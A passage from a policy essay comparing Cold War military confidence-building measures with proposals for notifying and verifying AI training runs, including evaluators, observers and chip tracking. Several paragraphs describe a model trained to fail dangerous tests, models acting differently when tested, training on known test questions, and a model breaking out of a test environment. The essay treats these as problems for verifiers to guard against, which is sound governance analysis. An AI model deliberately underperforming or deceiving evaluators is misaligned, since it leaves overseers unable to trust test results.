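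The value of these pledges depends on details that a company can settle privately, such as who chooses and pays the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's permission. Timing also matters, because an evaluator who sees a run from its first day will learn far more than one who arrives at a checkpoint with a list of tests.

China's rules contain no equivalent. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao says the current rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a laboratory. A Chinese standards committee has come closer in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, where it asks developers to check safety during training. The framework also lists the risks that a model will deceive its evaluators or break out of a test environment. But it is only guidance and creates no enforceable right of access.

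An embedded evaluator would see far more than any foreign officer saw at a manoeuvre, but would report to different people. A Norwegian officer at a Soviet exercise reported to his own government, which could act on what he told it because he worked for nobody else. An evaluator inside Anthropic would report to Anthropic, to the evaluator's own organisation and perhaps to the American government, and the Chinese government would learn only what one of them decided to pass on.

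A rival government would also have reason to doubt what it heard. Amodei's essay combines the proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a package by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Chinese officials would be unlikely to see an evaluator as neutral if it was chosen by a company that wants to hold their country back, and American officials would be just as wary of one approved by the Chinese authorities. Investors rely on auditors paid by the audited company partly because a court can punish a false audit, but a rival government has no such court to turn to.

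Still, embedded evaluators could improve the notices that their own government sends. They would know when a run had started, grown or stopped, and could correct a company that understated it. Their government would then be less likely to send a false notice because a company had misled it, though other governments would have to take its word that the evaluators had checked.

### Spying, staging and choosing what to show

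Anyone who invites a rival's observers must assume that some of them are spies. After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France set up military liaison missions, ostensibly to improve relations among the occupying powers in Germany. Darilek writes that all four soon used the missions to gather intelligence. Observers can take more from a training run than from watching a tank division. An engineer who glimpses the run's settings can remember them and try them the next week, and one with access to the model's files might copy them or plant a hidden weakness.

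The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar fear about observation aircraft. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the visiting aircraft before the flight or provide one of its own. For AI, the host could provide the computers for visitors' tests and let the visitors take away only the agreed scores.

But a host that controls the equipment can stage the visit more easily. A developer could connect its guests to a weaker version of the model, or to one trained to fail the dangerous tests. Some models might behave differently under test without anyone arranging it, which is the risk the Chinese framework names. An agreed set of questions makes results comparable, but a developer that has seen the questions can train the model on them. It would be better for the two sides to agree on types of question and a large pool of examples, from which the visitors would draw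 at random on the day.

A host can also hide a training run simply by choosing which ones to show. Suppose a country does ten large training runs in a year, one of which would alarm its rival. If the host decides which five to open, it can leave that one out every time. If the visitors choose five at random, they have a 50% chance of including it, and even two visits give them a 20% chance. A few visits chosen by the visitors are therefore more useful than many chosen by the host. In 1978 the Soviet Union made the choice itself, inviting observers to an exercise near Minsk but not to the one in East Germany.

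Neutral observers could help prevent both spying and staging. The Warsaw Pact sent officers to neutral countries' exercises while it was still refusing NATO's invitations, which suggests that governments find neutrals easier to deal with. Moscow could also dismiss complaints about access as propaganda more easily when they came from NATO than when they came from the Swiss. For AI, a neutral team could run the tests and tell both governments only whether the model had passed. Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, is a possible candidate. But few neutral countries have enough specialists, and any team that both sides trusted with their best models would be an attractive target for spies from other countries.

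Reciprocity gives each side a reason to treat its guests well. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Each government let its rival's instruments into one of its most secret sites, knowing that its own team's access depended on how it treated the visitors. The United States and China could similarly test one AI model from each country, using the same questions for both and with both teams present.

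### When the invitations stop

Under the Final Act, invitations were to be made "in a spirit of reciprocity", so when the Warsaw Pact stopped inviting NATO observers, NATO countries could have closed their own exercises to Warsaw Pact observers. But they had little to gain by retaliating, as with notices.

American AI companies, which would have to agree to give foreign testers access to their most valuable products, would be less patient. If Beijing stopped inviting American testers, the companies would ask why Chinese testers should still come, and Washington would struggle to answer. The arrangement would last longer if the tests were useful to the host too. A company whose AI agents have broken into other people's computers has its own reasons to want outsiders to check whether the next model will do the same.

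Once the Warsaw Pact had stopped inviting NATO observers to any large exercise, NATO could learn very little about a particular exercise from not being invited. A missing notice is similarly uninformative when a state seldom sends any. No one could call this a breach either, because invitations were voluntary until 1986, when states made them compulsory for the largest exercises. Negotiators on AI could keep observation voluntary in general but promise a small fixed minimum, such as one joint test in each country every year, in a month named in advance. If one side then cancelled, the other could ask why the test promised for that month had not taken place.

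## From voluntary notice to verification

In Stockholm in September 1986, the signatories of the Final Act made most of its voluntary measures compulsory and gave each state the right to send inspectors to another's territory without an invitation. If the weak promise of 1975 led to this stronger one, governments have a good reason to begin with a weak promise about AI training runs.

### What changed at Stockholm

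The table compares the 1975 rule with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986).

| Matter | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for a parachute assault or a landing from the sea |
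| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days, but none for alerts that surprise the troops themselves |
| Area | Europe, but only a 250 km zone of the Soviet Union | The whole of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals |
| Troop movements | Optional notice | Compulsory notice of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks moving to join a large exercise or to gather in one place |
| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
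| Very large exercises | No restriction | Forbidden above 40,000 troops unless in the calendar, and above 75,000 unless announced a year earlier still |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory invitation to every signatory from 17,000 troops (5,000 for assaults and landings) |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal, up to three times a year in each country |
| Legal force | Politically binding | Politically binding |

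The rule on movements closed the gap that American officials had considered using for the Reforger airlift. Governments also had to list tanks and artillery in each notice and mention links with other notifiable activities, as Holst had suggested in 1977.

The restriction on very large exercises was weaker than the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* suggested, which described it as at least one year's notice above 40,000 troops and two years' above 75,000. The agreement's text only sets deadlines of 15 November, so a state could hold an exercise of 50,000 troops in early January less than seven weeks after announcing it.

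A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours in the area and could use their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites.

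The West had wanted inspectors to fly in their own aircraft or in planes from neutral countries. Ambassador Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, told Congress that the East had insisted on using the host's planes (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). As a partial remedy, the negotiators let an inspector read the plane's navigation instruments, so the crew could not secretly take the team to the wrong place.

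The limit of three inspections created another problem, because a country's allies could use up its quota with friendly visits. In a statement attached to the text and printed in the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the signatories agreed not to use their alliances this way. Darilek thinks three inspections may have been too few to prevent a misunderstanding even without such abuse.

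### How much the 1975 promise contributed

The Final Act made notification voluntary, but it also allowed for stronger measures later and set up review meetings where states could propose them. In January 1978, France proposed a conference on the whole of Europe "from the Atlantic to the Urals", which would deal first with confidence-building measures and later with cuts in conventional forces. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* recounts that the European Communities supported the first part in November 1979 and NATO followed within weeks. At the Madrid review meeting in September 1983, all 35 states agreed on terms for the conference, which required the new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe.

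The Soviet Union therefore accepted the principle of verification eighteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. But it had not accepted inspectors, and it hoped to use the conference to obstruct NATO's imminent deployment of American missiles in Europe.

Two months later, when the missiles began to arrive, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons, and the talks on long-range missiles and troop reductions also stopped. But the Stockholm conference opened on schedule in January 1984, with the American and Soviet foreign ministers present, and for a time it was the only working arms negotiation between the blocs. Kosaka credits the confidence-building talks with keeping the CSCE alive after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981. Governments that disagreed bitterly about human rights still agreed on the need to reduce the risk of war.

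But the negotiations did not bring inspection much closer at first. According to the State Department's history of the conference, delegates spent the first eighteen months mainly debating its purpose. NATO wanted detailed measures, while the Soviet side wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

In January 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Gorbachev agreed to put aside naval activities, which had blocked the talks, and the Soviet side then accepted annual calendars. The Soviet concession on inspection came last, when Western governments had almost given up on it. On 25 June, West Germany handed Britain a draft compromise that replaced inspection with better treatment of observers. The next day, Gorbachev took the unusual step of inviting his Stockholm negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making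 body. Kosaka writes that Gorbachev supported Grinevsky on inspection against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff. Grinevsky later told the conference, "We could . . . agree to the conduct of on-site inspections", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. Akhromeyev himself then came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union accepted inspection.

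Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to Gorbachev, Grinevsky and the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who overcame opposition from the army and the KGB. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl accident in April was decisive. Lundin writes that the military in several countries strongly opposed inspection, so resistance was not limited to Moscow.

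The voluntary stage helps explain how quickly an agreement followed Moscow's decision to accept inspectors, but not the decision itself. Delegates adopted the document only 88 days after the Politburo meeting because they already had a mandate, drafts and years of practice in arguing over the details. Even without the conference, Gorbachev might well have accepted inspection elsewhere. In December 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles that allowed much more intrusive inspections, and its negotiators had not needed a decade of voluntary notices first.

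Lachowski is similarly cautious about the next step, the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The confidence-building measures may have been a catalyst, but he attributes the treaty to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

### A voluntary measure that never led to inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975, a few months before the Helsinki summit, and banned biological weapons without providing for inspectors. In September 1986, the month of the Stockholm agreement, its members decided to exchange information about high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and related subjects. Experts agreed on the reporting forms the following April. The members expanded the exchange in 1991, and in 1995 they began negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits.

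The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, but would expose secrets about drug companies' work and the country's defences against biological attack. Other governments disagreed, but did not go ahead without the United States. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, but they still have no system of routine inspection.

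While Gorbachev was admitting inspectors to Soviet military exercises, his government was running a huge secret biological weapons programme and submitting forms that did not mention it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. So a more open leader was not enough to make the Soviet government honest about its laboratories as well as its armies.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute this difference to how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, an inspector needs closer access to detect cheating. Inspection is hardest when the technology is also widespread, because closer access then exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

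A tank division in the field is plainly military, and inspectors can count its tanks without seeing any company's trade secrets. A fermenter can make either vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, inspectors might need to see a drug company's strains, records and methods.

AI resembles biology on both counts. The same chips can train a commercial assistant or a model for military hacking, and a data centre's customers may include banks, hospitals and an army. But a large training run is much harder to fit into an ordinary building than a secret biological laboratory is. It needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Inspectors could therefore start by counting the chips, which is easier than checking how people use them.

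### Eleven years compared with the speed of AI

Even if AI could follow the European path, eleven years would be too long. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using an 80% success threshold.

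If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, it grows 256-fold in 32 months, the duration of the Stockholm conference. Models that started at one-hour tasks when the delegates first met would have reached tasks of more than six working weeks by the end of the conference. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR warns that its tests cannot reliably measure the best current models. But at that rate, even the 88 days between the Politburo meeting and the final agreement would be most of a doubling period.

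AI hardware changes more slowly than the models. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and its chips stay useful for several years, so a verification system that tracks chips would remain useful longer than one designed around the abilities of a particular model.

### What inspectors could verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming the results of tests on a model. It assumes any cheater would be a government with ample resources.

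| Task | Method | Readiness | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Possible now, if governments allow access | Chips that the owner never declared |
| Locate chips | Each chip reports its own location | Needs chips that better resist tampering | A stolen digital key can fake the report |
| Rule out a large run | Inspectors repeat samples of the logged work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | The samples contain trade secrets |
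| Rule out a large run | The owner limits the data flowing between groups of chips | Needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Training methods that exchange less data |
| Rule out a large run | A sealed device monitors each chip | One design might take under two years to develop and test | Tampering by a state |
| Confirm test results | The chip runs the test in a protected area that neither side can read | Basic versions expected soon | A state may break the protection, and the tests may miss dangers |

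A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. However, an owner who extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign replies can put it in another machine near the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind for customers to install.

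Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres, because a developer can split one training run across many sites. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but ten such sites working together could do it in about two months if they lost little efficiency.

Inspectors could rule out a hidden run by checking the owner's log and showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the assumed speed. The 100,000 chips at one large site provide 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors who can explain 5% of them know that the site did not complete such a run that month. But a country with a million chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and the same run would use only about 0.8% of them. Inspectors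 would have to explain more than 99% of the country's chip-hours to rule it out.

The inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of that work. If the owner logged the secret run as something else, each chip-hour they picked at random would have a 0.8% chance of belonging to it. With about 290 samples, they would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry. This works only if the log covers every chip and the inspectors can recognise a false entry when they repeat the work.

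To repeat a sample, inspectors need the developer's code, data and a saved copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, but admit that this is a lot to ask. The Stockholm negotiators had a similar problem when they could not agree on neutral aircraft. They settled for the host's planes because inspectors could still look out of the window. In a data centre controlled by the host, inspectors would see only what the host's computers showed them.

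Limiting the data flow would avoid the need to see any code. The owner would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Answering users' questions requires little traffic between groups because text takes few bytes, but training one model across many groups requires them to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut this to less than six hours, still far too slow for an ordinary training run with thousands of updates.

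However, developers are working on methods that exchange corrections much less often. Reinforcement learning is an even bigger difficulty, because the separate groups could produce the model's attempts at a task as text and send them to a smaller cluster for training.

To confirm the results of a test, inspectors also have to know they have the right model. They can compute a digital fingerprint of its parameters and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. But a match only identifies the model, and a poor test can still miss a dangerous ability.

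These checks would also not cover every kind of notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future research. If governments also had to announce a model's first internal use, inspectors would need to know about every working copy, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult.

Questioning people may be easier than inspecting machines. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work for verifying many kinds of claim. Relying on these methods would favour less open countries, because an engineer in China who reported a secret training run to foreign inspectors would face severe punishment.

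Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to very soon, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But they assume strong political support, and say that most of the methods need years of research. In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They described six largely independent approaches, some of which rely on the chips' own security features, some on separate monitoring devices, and some on people. They noted that many of the technologies had not been built or tested against serious attack.

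### Notice first or verification first

Supporters of starting with notice can argue that governments could begin now, without any of this technology. Negotiators would also learn from regular notices which terms were too vague, as they did from the Helsinki measures. If a leader later decided to accept inspection, as Gorbachev did, the two sides could agree on the details sooner.

Voluntary notice risks becoming a substitute for verification. A government can point to its notices as proof of good faith while it resists inspection, as the Soviet Union did before the Belgrade meeting. Time alone will not turn notices into inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has had an information exchange for nearly forty years and still has no inspection system.

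In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that fears AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would begin with verified limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and monitor every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach that limit.

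If a single secret run could be catastrophic, an unverified promise not to conduct one offers little protection, and MIRI's strict rules make sense. But they require far more than Moscow accepted in 1986, when inspectors could visit a country at most three times a year, for up to two days each time. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Waiting for it would leave rivals without even basic information about each other's runs.

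The two strategies are compatible if governments do not treat notice as the final stage. At Madrid in 1983, the Helsinki states agreed that the next measures would be verifiable, three years before they agreed on how to verify them. Negotiators on AI could likewise set a date for adding inspections and fund research on the tools in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart list several tools that need early development, including sealed monitoring devices, trusted data centres and chips that can run models but not train them.

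Recent calls to slow AI down make that research more urgent. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed industry coordination and international cooperation, as well as evaluators. Companies or governments that agreed on a pace would need to know that the others were keeping to it, and they would need much the same tools to enforce a limit on training. Those tools would also be useful for notices, even if nobody agreed to slow down.

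### The Vienna Document before the invasion of Ukraine

States replaced the Stockholm Document with the Vienna Document in 1990 and strengthened the new document several times, most recently in 2011. It lets a state that is worried about another's unusual military activity ask for an explanation, which the other state must give within 48 hours. The worried state can then call a meeting.

Ukraine used this procedure in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near its border, and Russia did not attend the meeting. During the next build-up, in January 2022, Latvia reported that Russia had refused a Latvian inspection, citing the pandemic. In February, Ukraine again asked for an explanation. Russia provided none and boycotted the meeting that followed.

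Russian troops were also exercising in Belarus that month. Russian officials said the exercise stayed within the Vienna Document's limits, although NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced the Russians would stay. Four days later, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. Kosaka cites the invasion as an example of manoeuvres concealing an attack, the danger Europeans had worried about since Czechoslovakia was invaded in 1968.

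Darilek had expected an attacker's refusal to admit inspectors to serve as a warning. Russia's refusal in 2022 did, but Ukraine's supporters learned little from it, because American officials had been warning of an invasion for months, using satellite pictures and other intelligence. The dispute under the Vienna Document mainly put Russia's evasions on record. With AI, foreign intelligence is less likely to supply the missing information when one side stops cooperating.

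The Vienna Document still exists, but Russia no longer applies it, and any revision needs Russia's consent. Russia has also left the other two main agreements on military transparency and conventional forces in Europe. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2021, after the United States left in 2020, and it withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in 2023. The NATO members then suspended their participation in the conventional forces treaty.

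Negotiators on AI should therefore consider what each side would still know if the other stopped cooperating. A promise to announce future training runs would immediately become useless, but a verified list of the locations of a country's chips would stay useful until the owners moved or replaced most of them, which might take a few years.
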